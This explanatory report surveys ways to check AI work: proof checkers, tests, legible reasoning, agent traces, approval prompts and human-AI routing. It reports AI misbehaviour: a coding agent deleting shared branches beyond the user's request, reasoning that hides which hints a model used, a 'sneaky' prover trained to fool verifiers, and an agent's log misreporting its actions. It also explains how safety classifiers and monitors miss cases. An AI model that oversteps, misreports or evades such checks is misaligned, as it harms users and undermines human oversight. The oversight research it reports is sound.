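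The theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee formulated stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on, a problem no proof checker would have detected.

The two cases probably differ because VP ≠ VNP concerns objects that mathematicians can define in a few lines, while stating the Yang–Mills result requires defining what counts as the right kind of physical theory. A non-expert could perhaps learn to read the VP ≠ VNP statement in an afternoon. For Yang–Mills, that person has little choice but to trust the committee. The proof checker reduced the work for experts, but what remained needed some of the best available.

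### Bugs in the proof checker

Checkers are software, so they can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a formal "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, you will eventually reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, a second checker by a different programmer.

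The disproof exploited a separate bug in each program, as Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, and Lean's developers published a fix an hour after receiving the report. Using two independent checkers is therefore still a good precaution, as long as both are up to date.

Lean now comes with four additional checkers. One, con-leche, has its own formal proof of consistency, which rules out programming mistakes in its checking rules but not in the compiler that turns it into a working program. The developers translated it into another programming language to guard against compiler mistakes (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Breitner, who created con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that mathematicians used it in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann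 hypothesis.

Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. For now, a checked proof is much more likely to mislead someone because the statement it proves was badly chosen than because an AI exploited a bug.

### Results that anyone can recalculate

Few questions outside mathematics have formal proofs, but some answers are easy to confirm by calculation. One example is the origin of the "seeds" behind the elliptic curves in a widely used American standard for digital signatures. The National Security Agency supplied these long numbers without explanation, and some people worried that it had chosen them to make the curves secretly breakable. The best available explanation was that an NSA employee had derived them from a joke, perhaps "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

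Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) traces the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves to drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started with the time on the computer's clock. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the solution three years earlier, wrote his own program to follow the procedure, and it reproduced the seeds (Valsorda, 2026, *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*).

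This is convincing because luck can't explain the match. The generator has about 2³² possible starting values, while a seed is one of 2¹⁶⁰ possible numbers. The chance that any starting value would immediately produce a given seed by accident is about

2³² / 2¹⁶⁰ = 1 / 2¹²⁸

or roughly one in 340 million million million million million million. Nobody has to know how Claude found the answer, or decide whether its account is more credible than the employee's memory.

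But the match with Valsorda's program shows only where the published numbers came from. The program's procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the agency published, and neither Valsorda nor Anthropic's researchers found a good explanation for why the rest were skipped.

Most calculations don't have a published number to match, so recalculating them proves less. Suppose a chatbot tells the tenant that her landlord owes her $108 in interest, based on 2% a year for three years on a $1,800 deposit. A calculator confirms that 1,800 × 0.02 × 3 = 108, but not that the law entitles her to 2%, or to any interest at all. Rerunning an AI's data analysis has the same weakness. If the program leaves out half the patients in a medical study by mistake, it will leave them out again and produce the same result. Someone who writes a new program from the description of the method, as Valsorda did,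 is more likely to notice the error.

### Code that passes its tests

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Take the earlier function that should open a file only if it is inside the folder `/safedir`. It would pass both of these tests:

- Given "/safedir/report.txt", it opens the file.
- Given "/etc/passwd", it refuses.

Tests cover only some inputs, and a program can be wrong on all the others. A program meant to open only files in "/safedir" could pass its tests and still open "/safedir-private/passwords.txt" if nobody tested a folder with a similar name. The faulty Django changes in Shen and colleagues' experiment had all passed the usual tests.

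Tests help people who can't program, because they can often understand an example even when they can't read the code. A payroll clerk can tell whether someone who worked 45 hours should get five hours of overtime. She can also add unusual cases that a programmer wouldn't know about, such as an employee who changed contracts mid-month. This works less well if the AI writes both the program and the tests, because both may contain the same misunderstanding of the task.

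A formal specification describes what the program must do on every possible input, and a proof checker can confirm that the program meets it. For the file function, the specification could say that the path must begin with "/safedir/", including the final slash. The original function would fail this check, but a version with the extra slash would pass and would never accept a folder with a similar name.

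The specification could still be wrong. Many computers allow links, which are small files that redirect to other files. If someone put a link to the passwords inside `/safedir`, the path would still begin with `/safedir`, and the function would open the passwords. As in the twin prime problem, the proof would be valid but the specification would be wrong, because it covers only the text of the path and the user cares about where the file really is.

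Until recently, specifications mattered little to ordinary software because proving that a program met one took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs are about the compiled code, the version a computer runs, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the programmer's text correctly. But a security property covers only part of what users want, so a library can be provably secure in some respect and still return wrong answers.

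### Quotations that match their source

A program can also compare a quotation with its source, letter by letter, as Jain's fact-checking assistant did. This check reliably catches invented quotations as long as the source is genuine, and it would have caught many of the fake passages in court filings.

Matching a quotation to its source doesn't show whether the quotation supports the claim. Suppose a statute reads, "The landlord may keep the deposit if the tenant leaves without notice, unless the landlord failed to register it." A chatbot could quote only the part before "unless." The words would match exactly, but a tenant whose landlord never registered the deposit would give up money that belongs to her. The quotation could also come from a repealed version of the law.

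In *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (2022), Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind studied GopherCite, an early system of this kind that had to back its answers with exact quotations from web pages. Raters judged its answers high quality 80% of the time on one set of factual questions and 67% of the time on questions that asked for an explanation. Exact quotations supported some false answers. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted the advertising slogan.

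A tool that showed the whole paragraph around each quotation would let the checker see the missing half of a sentence, but not an exception in another chapter. To find that exception, the checker needs someone, or another AI, to look for passages that contradict the claim.

### Training an AI to write solutions that are easy to check

Most answers cannot be checked mechanically, so a person has to read the argument. Developers can at least train a model to write arguments that are easy to follow and check, a quality researchers call legibility.

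Suppose a shop cuts the price of a coat by 20%, then cuts the new price by 10%, and the coat now costs $72. What did it cost originally? Here are three answers:

- "72 / 0.72 = 100."
- "Before the second cut, it cost 72 / 0.9 = $80. Before the first, it cost 80 / 0.8 = $100."
- "The cuts add up to 30%, so it originally cost 72 / 0.7 = $102.86."

The shortest answer is correct but doesn't show where 0.72 came from. The answer that works through both steps from $100 is easier to check. The last answer is just as clear, but it is wrong because the second cut should be taken from the already reduced price.

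In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train models to write clear and correct solutions to school mathematics problems with known answers. Training a strong model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to check. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging them as judging those of a less heavily trained model.

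The researchers then set up a game:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns from solutions with known answers to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A much stronger model, the helpful prover, earns a reward for solutions that are correct and that the verifier finds convincing.
3. A "sneaky" prover earns a reward for solutions that are wrong but that the verifier finds convincing.
4. The researchers train a new verifier on the provers' solutions, including the latest deceptive ones, and the game continues.

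The verifier is deliberately small, because a helpful prover that only had to convince another strong model might skip steps that a person needs. The sneaky prover keeps the verifier from accepting solutions that only look good, so the verifier became harder to fool over several rounds.

As the game went on, people with limited time also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although nobody had trained the provers on human judgements. But they became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Unlike the verifier, they hadn't learned from that prover's tricks. A solution's clarity is therefore weak evidence that it is correct, unless the reader knows that it came from a model trained to be helpful.

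The game improved accuracy about half as much as training only for right answers did. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax", and a company whose customers mostly want right answers may not accept it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check, without changing the answer.

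The method also depends on known answers, both to train the verifier and to check the provers' solutions. School mathematics has plenty of these, but a developer may have none for legal summaries. It is unclear how well legibility learned on mathematics problems would carry over to such summaries.

### Whether newer models' reasoning is still readable

Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers often train them mainly on whether the final answer is right. Kirchner's results suggest that this reasoning would become harder to read, and in some models it has. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 reasoning models. Most, though not Claude, sometimes produced reasoning that people couldn't follow and then gave a readable answer. Some of the unreadable parts were useful, since accuracy fell by 53% when a model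 had to rely only on the readable ones.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported more encouraging results in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). They had an AI grade whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly on difficult problems. The two papers tested different models in different ways, and companies have since replaced most of those models, so we can't infer much from either result about a particular model today.

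Readable text can also take more work to write than it seems. Claude wrote both its VP ≠ VNP paper and the formal proof, but Anthropic's researchers helped improve the paper's presentation.

A model's readable reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers put hints into questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of the cases where it had used one. Someone checking a calculation of a coat's price can largely ignore this, because if every written step is correct, so is the answer, even if the model guessed $100 and invented the steps afterwards. But it matters a great deal to someone who reads the reasoning to find out what the AI was trying to do.

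## How can people check the work of agents on long tasks?

An agent's work on a long task consists of many actions, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. In one small experiment, a clearer record of the actions helped people check faster, but they didn't catch more errors. Asking people to approve every action works badly, because they soon approve almost everything. Current advice is to require human approval only for actions that are risky or hard to undo.

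### What changes when the output is a series of actions

Suppose a family in Seattle asks an agent how much they would save with annual aquarium passes if they visit four times a year. The agent looks up the prices online and returns one number. The family can easily check the arithmetic, but the number also depends on which page the agent read, which day's ticket price it used, and whether it assumed they live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price.

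People can check an agent's work on a long task by reading its trace, the record of its plans, actions and summaries, often with screenshots. Traces are long, and people usually do something else while an agent works, so they haven't seen the events that the trace records.

By then, it is also too late to fix some mistakes. Anthropic keeps a log of cases where its coding agent, Claude Code, went further than the user wanted. In one case, a user asked it to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on a program). The agent issued a command to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer.

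### What people miss in an ordinary trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that operates a web browser. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company who were somewhat familiar with agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and read the trace, which described every action and grouped the actions under short summaries. They still ended up with many wrong results:

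- Adding a pizza to an online shopping cart went wrong in one of nine completed attempts.
- Listing all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site went wrong in five of ten.
- Calculating the savings from aquarium passes went wrong in ten of twelve.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

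A trace can also be wrong. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

Participants also changed their minds about what they wanted. Some added dishes to their order after seeing the menu. One noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that was "probably good enough". Aquarium prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. Even an agent that never misread a page would need someone to make these decisions.

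### Flowchart, citations or checklist

The second study compared three shorter ways to present a trace. All three linked to screenshots with the relevant details highlighted, and the full trace was still available. Eight of the twelve participants had also taken part in the first study.

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- The citation design explained the answer in a short text, with links from names and actions to the screenshots.
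- The specification was a checklist of requirements that the answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family buying passes would bring no guests.

Participants had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Design | Accuracy where the agent was right | Accuracy where the agent was wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 92% | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
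| Citations | 83% | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 100% | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable. The flowchart may have encouraged this, because it showed that the agent had looked in sensible places but not whether it had correctly read what was there. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. One ranked the checklist first because it was the only design that showed this.

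These results are only suggestive, because each design was tested on its own three tasks, and the checklist's tasks may have been easier. The gap between 39% and 65% is a difference of six judgements.

### Quicker checking, but no more errors caught

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues attached the checklist to the full trace. Users could click on a requirement to go to the step and screenshot that supported it. A green tick meant that the agent had met the requirement, a red cross meant that something contradicted it, and a yellow question mark meant that it was unclear whether the agent had met it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. They had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. Half of the answers were wrong.

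The last column of the next table gives the effect size as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a small correction for sample size. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
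| Time per answer when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose only because they rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface.

With so few people, even the larger effects are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the −0.65 runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the interface may not have saved any time. The interval for the 0.85 starts very close to zero. The −0.65 also covers only the errors people caught, and the saving across all answers was 12 seconds.

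The interface may have failed to expose the agent's errors because it repeated them. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand, following the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. Raters in Jain's fact-checking experiment had a similar problem when the AI's reasoning repeated its mistakes. In the interface study, participants also tended to check what was easy, such as arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. Many redid the task on the web, which could have hidden a real difference between the interfaces.

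Extra confidence in wrong answers could do more harm in everyday use, when people are less willing to redo the work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the rows of green ticks contributed to the extra confidence. Researchers could test a checklist that leaves the boxes empty for the user to fill in.

### How developers oversee coding agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They listed files it must not delete, worked out a plan with it, and split the job into small pieces that they could test separately.

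They rarely watched the agent work, probably because the pieces were small enough to review afterwards. Some looked into a problem only when a run took unusually long. One found that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, so stopping it and starting again was easier.

Reviewing the finished code was hard because there was so much of it and the developers hadn't written it. Each time they asked the agent to fix something, they also had to check that it hadn't changed anything else. They relied on four shortcuts:

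- If the plan looked good, they assumed that the agent had followed it.
- If the code passed its tests, they treated it as correct.
- They skimmed the changes and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- When they didn't know the programming language or library, they trusted the agent.

The first of these is much like accepting an answer because the flowchart looks reasonable. The last is the most worrying, because it means people do the least checking when they know the least. One developer who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier released a feature written in it, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

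Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that the shortcuts are necessary because nobody can follow everything an agent does. Developers checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that other people's systems depended on, while another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations. But interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks in mid-2025, and the shortcuts might work less well on longer ones.

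### Approval requests

Asking permission before each action is meant to prevent harm. But Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its requests, and the paid testers mentioned earlier let most of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic found that the testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

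People pay more attention to some requests than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual actions. They may reject a plan just because they want a different approach, but they are evidently reading the plans. A plan lets them make one decision about the whole task while changing course is still easy.

Many users avoid the requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule allowing some commands to run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), which introduces an alternative, notes that constant requests also prevent people from leaving a long task to run.

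In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier reviews risky actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't affect its decisions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, it missed 17%, usually because it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Users know much better than the classifier what they agreed to, which is a reason to keep asking them about the most serious actions. Anthropic, which makes the product tested, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

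Experienced users seem to be moving away from approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they let the agent work alone for longer but interrupt it more often, particularly on complex tasks.

### Reviewing in batches

A person could also let an AI work without interruption and review its records later, many at a time. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors who did this for three months. An AI learning assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five of its conversations a week. These conversations were much simpler than an agent's trace, but reviewing them afterwards was a similar job.

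The tutors had enough time, but they found the work repetitive and didn't know whether their comments changed anything. The comments led to only one update of the assistant, in the ninth week.

At the same time, the researchers added several features to the interface. Tutors liked filtering the conversations and sharing interesting ones with each other. Some also wanted to group similar conversations so that they wouldn't have to write the same comment repeatedly. But the tutors still doubted that their reviews mattered, and Faas and colleagues think no interface can solve that problem. An employer would have to act on the reviews and tell the reviewers what came of them.

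The study did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors missed. Still, bored reviewers who see no result from their work are unlikely to stay attentive for long.

### Testing whether people understand the work

A manager can see that an employee approved an agent's work but not whether the employee understood it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes a way for AI companies to find out:

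1. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and study it.
2. They call in the people responsible at short notice, so that there is little time to cram.
3. In a meeting of about 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. They may not use AI to produce their answers.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands it.

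At least one person must understand each important part, but nobody has to explain why an AI model behaves as it does. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

The proposal puts the cost of a trial with 22 audits at about 1,000 hours for the auditors and 150 for the company's staff, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit. This leaves out the time needed to introduce the auditors to the company and give them access to its systems. If a tenth of all the work would fail an audit, 22 randomly chosen audits would find at least one failure with a probability of

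1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%

No company has tried this yet. Passing would show that a team understands its work, but the work could still be wrong, and the grading rules explicitly don't count errors of scientific judgement as failures. The main benefit might be that people read more carefully because they expect questions. The proposal cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

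The audits need auditors who know as much as the team does, so they could help a company that isn't sure its experts still read what their agents produce, but not someone who lacks the expertise.

### Choosing when to check

People can check an agent before each action, at intervals or only at the end.

| Method | What it can prevent | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | Harm from the action itself | People stop reading the requests | A few serious actions |
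| Reviewing in batches | Repeats of the same mistake | The work is dull and the harm may already be done | Many similar actions that are easy to undo |
| Checking only the outcome | Use of a wrong result | Hidden assumptions and side effects are easy to miss | Results that are easy to test, from actions that do no lasting damage |

Experts currently advise combining these methods. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long and complex tasks. They recommend asking people for a decision only at defined points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible the action is. An agent that proves reliable could then get more freedom. The report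 cites a Singapore government framework that suggests four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set.

The report also calls for ways to stop an agent that the agent can't disable, and for ways to undo its actions. Being able to undo actions gives people more time to check them. If a company can restore deleted branches, someone can review the deletions at the end of the day instead of approving each one.

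This advice fits what we know about approval fatigue, but it draws mostly on government guidance and companies' own practices. Bengio and colleagues don't cite any experiment showing that people catch more errors when an agent asks them less often. Someone also has to decide in advance which actions are serious, and if they miss one, the agent will take it without asking.

The approach also does little to prevent wrong answers. None of the agent's steps in the aquarium task was risky or irreversible, so none would have triggered a request for approval. The family needed the agent to ask where they lived and which days they would visit. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study liked it when the agent asked about such choices, and two wanted it to ask all its questions at once.

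## Which outputs should a person check, and when should the person overrule the AI?

People can check only some of what AI systems produce, so someone has to choose which outputs they check. Random checks show how often an AI errs. Sending people the outputs that the AI is least sure about catches more errors for the same effort, but AI systems are often confidently wrong. Researchers also haven't yet found a reliable rule for when to use the person's answer instead of the AI's.

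### Random spot checks

Suppose a company's AI answers 10,000 customer emails a week and an employee has time to read 100 of the answers. If she picks them at random, the chance that she finds at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)ⁿ

where *f* is the share of answers that are bad, *d* is her catch rate and *n* is the number she reads. If 1% of the answers are bad and she recognises half of the bad ones she sees, her chance is about 39%. She would have to read about 600 answers to raise it to 95%. Doubling her catch rate would help almost exactly as much as doubling the number she reads.

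If she finds no bad answers in a week, that is weak evidence that the AI is doing well. Even if 6% of the answers were bad, she would find none about one week in 20. Her count will also be too low, because she misses half of the bad answers she checks. To correct for this, the company needs to know what share she catches, which it could estimate by mixing answers it knows are bad into the ones she checks. But like bugs planted in code, these may be easier or harder to spot than real mistakes.

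Random checks measure the AI's errors but remove very few of them. The employee will find, on average, one bad answer every two weeks, while the AI produces 100 a week. But random checks don't depend on a guess about where the errors are, so they are as likely to find a type of mistake that nobody expected as any other equally common type.

### Letting the AI's confidence decide

To catch more errors, the company can send people the outputs that are most likely to be wrong. Jain and colleagues tested a simple rule of this kind on their fact-checking task. They used the AI's verdict when the AI's confidence in it was above a threshold, and the raters' verdict otherwise.

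In the first wave of the experiment, 475 people together judged all 1,918 sentences without help, giving each sentence an average of five or six ratings. The majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The next table shows how many sentences each approach got right, calculated from these percentages.

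| Who decides | 1,638 more confident sentences | 280 least confident sentences | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 1,513 | 169 | 1,682 (87.7%) |
| Unaided people decide the least confident | 1,513 | 200 | 1,713 (89.3%) |
| People with evidence decide the least confident | 1,513 | 237 | 1,750 (91.2%) |

Jain and colleagues report 91.3% for the last row, and the difference is due to rounding. The raters in that row saw search results and quotations but not the AI's verdict, and their majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences.

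Routing also saved a lot of work. At 25 sentences an hour, raters spent about 60 hours judging the 280 sentences, or two hours for each extra sentence that the unaided raters got right. Rating all 1,918 sentences took more than 400 hours, and using those ratings alone would have given a worse result than the AI.

The evidence may have helped less than the table suggests. The raters who saw it took part later, and many had practised because anyone from the earlier experiments could join. In the third wave, when unaided raters had also had more practice, routing reached 90.3% without any evidence. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. But the gain doesn't depend on that exact threshold, since other thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone.

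### What confidence has to tell us

Routing worked here because, as the AI's confidence fell, its accuracy fell faster than people's. If people had found the same sentences just as hard as the AI did, sending them those sentences would have achieved nothing.

The AI's confidence was also fairly well calibrated, meaning it roughly matched how often the AI was right. To help a person choose which answers to check, though, confidence also needs to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. An AI that is right 88% of the time and states 88% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

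If people check only the outputs the AI is less confident about, they can miss many errors. In Jain's experiment, the AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were on the sentences it was more confident about, which nobody checked under this rule. Even if people had judged the other 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%.

### Confidently wrong answers

Jain measured confidence by how often repeated runs of the AI agreed. This measures consistency, so a model that misunderstood a question in the same way every time would still get a high confidence score.

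*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested three small open models on questions from companies' financial filings. Each question required a calculation, such as a percentage change between two years. The models answered each question once and then eight more times. When all eight repeats agreed with the first answer, that answer was still wrong in 15–23% of cases, depending on the model.

For one of the models, Qwen3-8B, 19% of all answers were these unanimous errors, and another 11% were errors where its repeated answers varied. A router that sent people only the questions with varying answers would therefore miss almost two-thirds of the model's errors.

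A model's internal activity sometimes reveals errors that its stated or measured confidence doesn't. Wang trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the numbers inside the model whether its answer was right. If reviewers had time to check 20% of Qwen's answers, a random selection would include 20% of the errors. A selection of the answers that Qwen itself rated least likely to be true would include 37%, and the probe's selection would include 45%. Because 30% of the answers were wrong, even a perfect selection could include only two-thirds of the errors.

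The probe helped most with calculations in which the model had read the right numbers but combined them wrongly. Using a probe requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong. It also requires access to the model's internals, which most companies that buy AI services don't have. The probe did noticeably worse on a second set of financial questions than on the kind it was trained on. These percentages count errors that reach a reviewer. If reviewers recognised 60% of the errors they saw, the probe's 45% would fall to 27%.

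### Opportunity and risk

Shi and colleagues measured how much could be gained by choosing well between a person's answer and an AI's. They used 3,957 items from eight datasets, most of them related to AI safety. Some items asked whether a household robot should carry out a task, others whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether an agent had behaved suspiciously. The 416 paid raters gave 35,613 judgements in total. Each item received three judgements without help and three with each of two kinds of AI help. The researchers took the most common answer in each set of three as the people's answer.

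The next table compares unaided people with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the *opportunity*, because using the people's answer on those items would correct an error by the AI. They call the 15.5% the *risk*, because using the people's answer there would replace a right answer with a wrong one. For any routing rule,

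accuracy = AI's accuracy + errors corrected − right answers replaced

A perfect rule for overruling the AI would correct the 12.7% of answers that the AI got wrong and the people got right, and would keep every answer the AI got right. This would raise accuracy from the AI's 65.3% to 78.0%, with errors only where both were wrong. Always using the people's answer would give 62.5%, because it would also replace correct AI answers with the people's wrong ones.

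The 78.0% is an upper limit that a real rule probably couldn't reach. Many of the questions had only two possible answers, so people will have got some right by guessing. A perfect rule gets credit for those guesses, but no real rule could predict which ones would be right.

People were nonetheless more useful partners for an AI than a second AI was. Perfect routing between Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash would have reached 74.9% on the test items, compared with 78–79% for either model paired with people. Gemini was slightly more accurate than people overall, but it shared more of Sonnet's errors. People corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

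### How little of the opportunity routing captured

Shi and colleagues tried three kinds of rule for choosing between the AI's answer and people's. The first chose the more confident side, measuring people's confidence by how much the raters agreed or how confident they said they were. The second used the people's answer when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold. The third used both sides' confidence to predict how likely each was to be right. The researchers combined these rules with different datasets, confidence measures and kinds of help, which gave 260 configurations.

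Routing averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources alone, even when the best rule for each configuration was chosen after seeing the test results. Xu and colleagues had earlier gained only 0.4 points from routing on a different set of tasks. When all the test items were pooled, using whichever source was more consistent beat Sonnet alone by 0.9 points, but perfect routing would have gained 12 points.

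The confidence scores were too weak to reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. If you pick one right and one wrong answer by Sonnet at random, the right one has the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For agreement among the human raters, the figure is only 64%. On unsafe tasks for the household robot, Sonnet repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, and this consistency prevented 39 corrections that people would have made.

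Some of the rules barely routed. One rule paired with Gemini never chose the people's answer, so it missed all 418 errors that people could have corrected. Ignoring a weak signal is sensible if the aim is to maximise average accuracy, but it leaves the human raters with no influence on the result.

### When people were right to disagree

The direction of a disagreement may be a better guide than confidence. Shi and colleagues counted who was right when unaided people and Sonnet disagreed on certain kinds of items. Here are their counts, rearranged by what someone could see before knowing the right answer:

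| Disagreement | People right | Sonnet right |
|---|---|---|
| People refuse a household task, Sonnet accepts it | 48 | 15 |
| People accept a household task, Sonnet refuses it | 1 | 2 |
| People call a trading agent's report honest, Sonnet calls it deceptive | 31 | 4 |
| People call a trading agent's report deceptive, Sonnet calls it honest | 0 | 2 |
| Cultural question, Sonnet marks several answers as true | 96 | 23 |
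| Cultural question, Sonnet marks exactly one answer as true | 20 | 133 |

A company using Sonnet to approve such household tasks would benefit from letting people veto them. A veto would have corrected 48 errors and wrongly blocked 15 tasks, and wrongly blocking a task is usually less harmful than wrongly approving one. On the trading reports, people were more useful for clearing honest reports that Sonnet had flagged.

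But these patterns come from looking back at the answers, and at least one is a quirk of the dataset. Almost all the cultural questions had exactly one true answer, so Sonnet was probably wrong whenever it marked several as true. A company would have to find the patterns for its own tasks and test them on new items.

Patterns from one set of tasks may not carry over to another. Shi and colleagues listed the kinds of questions on which people had beaten AI in Xu's study, such as facts that anyone can look up and scams that a layperson would recognise. They then had an AI read each new question and use the list to decide whether a person or AI should answer it. On average, this did about one point worse than using the AI's answers throughout, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

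### Help that removes the corrections

People can correct an AI only if they sometimes disagree with it. In Shi's experiment, people with AI help disagreed with the AI less often when it was wrong. In one kind of help, Sonnet gave raters up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. The other kind was the version of subtask delegation described earlier, in which Gemini split up the question and filled in most of the parts.

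| | Catch rate without help | Catch rate with help | Change where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy changed by no more than two points with either kind of help. But the drop in the catch rate left less to gain from routing. With raters who saw Sonnet's possible answers, even perfect routing could have reached only about 72% accuracy, instead of 78%.

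Sending an AI's uncertain answers to a person can fail to correct errors if the person sees the AI's suggestions. In one item, an AI trading agent bought shares after insider tips and then mentioned the tips in a report to its manager. The reference answer was that the report wasn't deceptive, and all three unaided raters agreed. The three raters who saw Sonnet's possible answers all called it deceptive, although they were less confident than the unaided raters. Sonnet's confidence was low enough that a router would have sent the item to a person, but this would have corrected the error only if that person hadn't seen Sonnet's suggestions.

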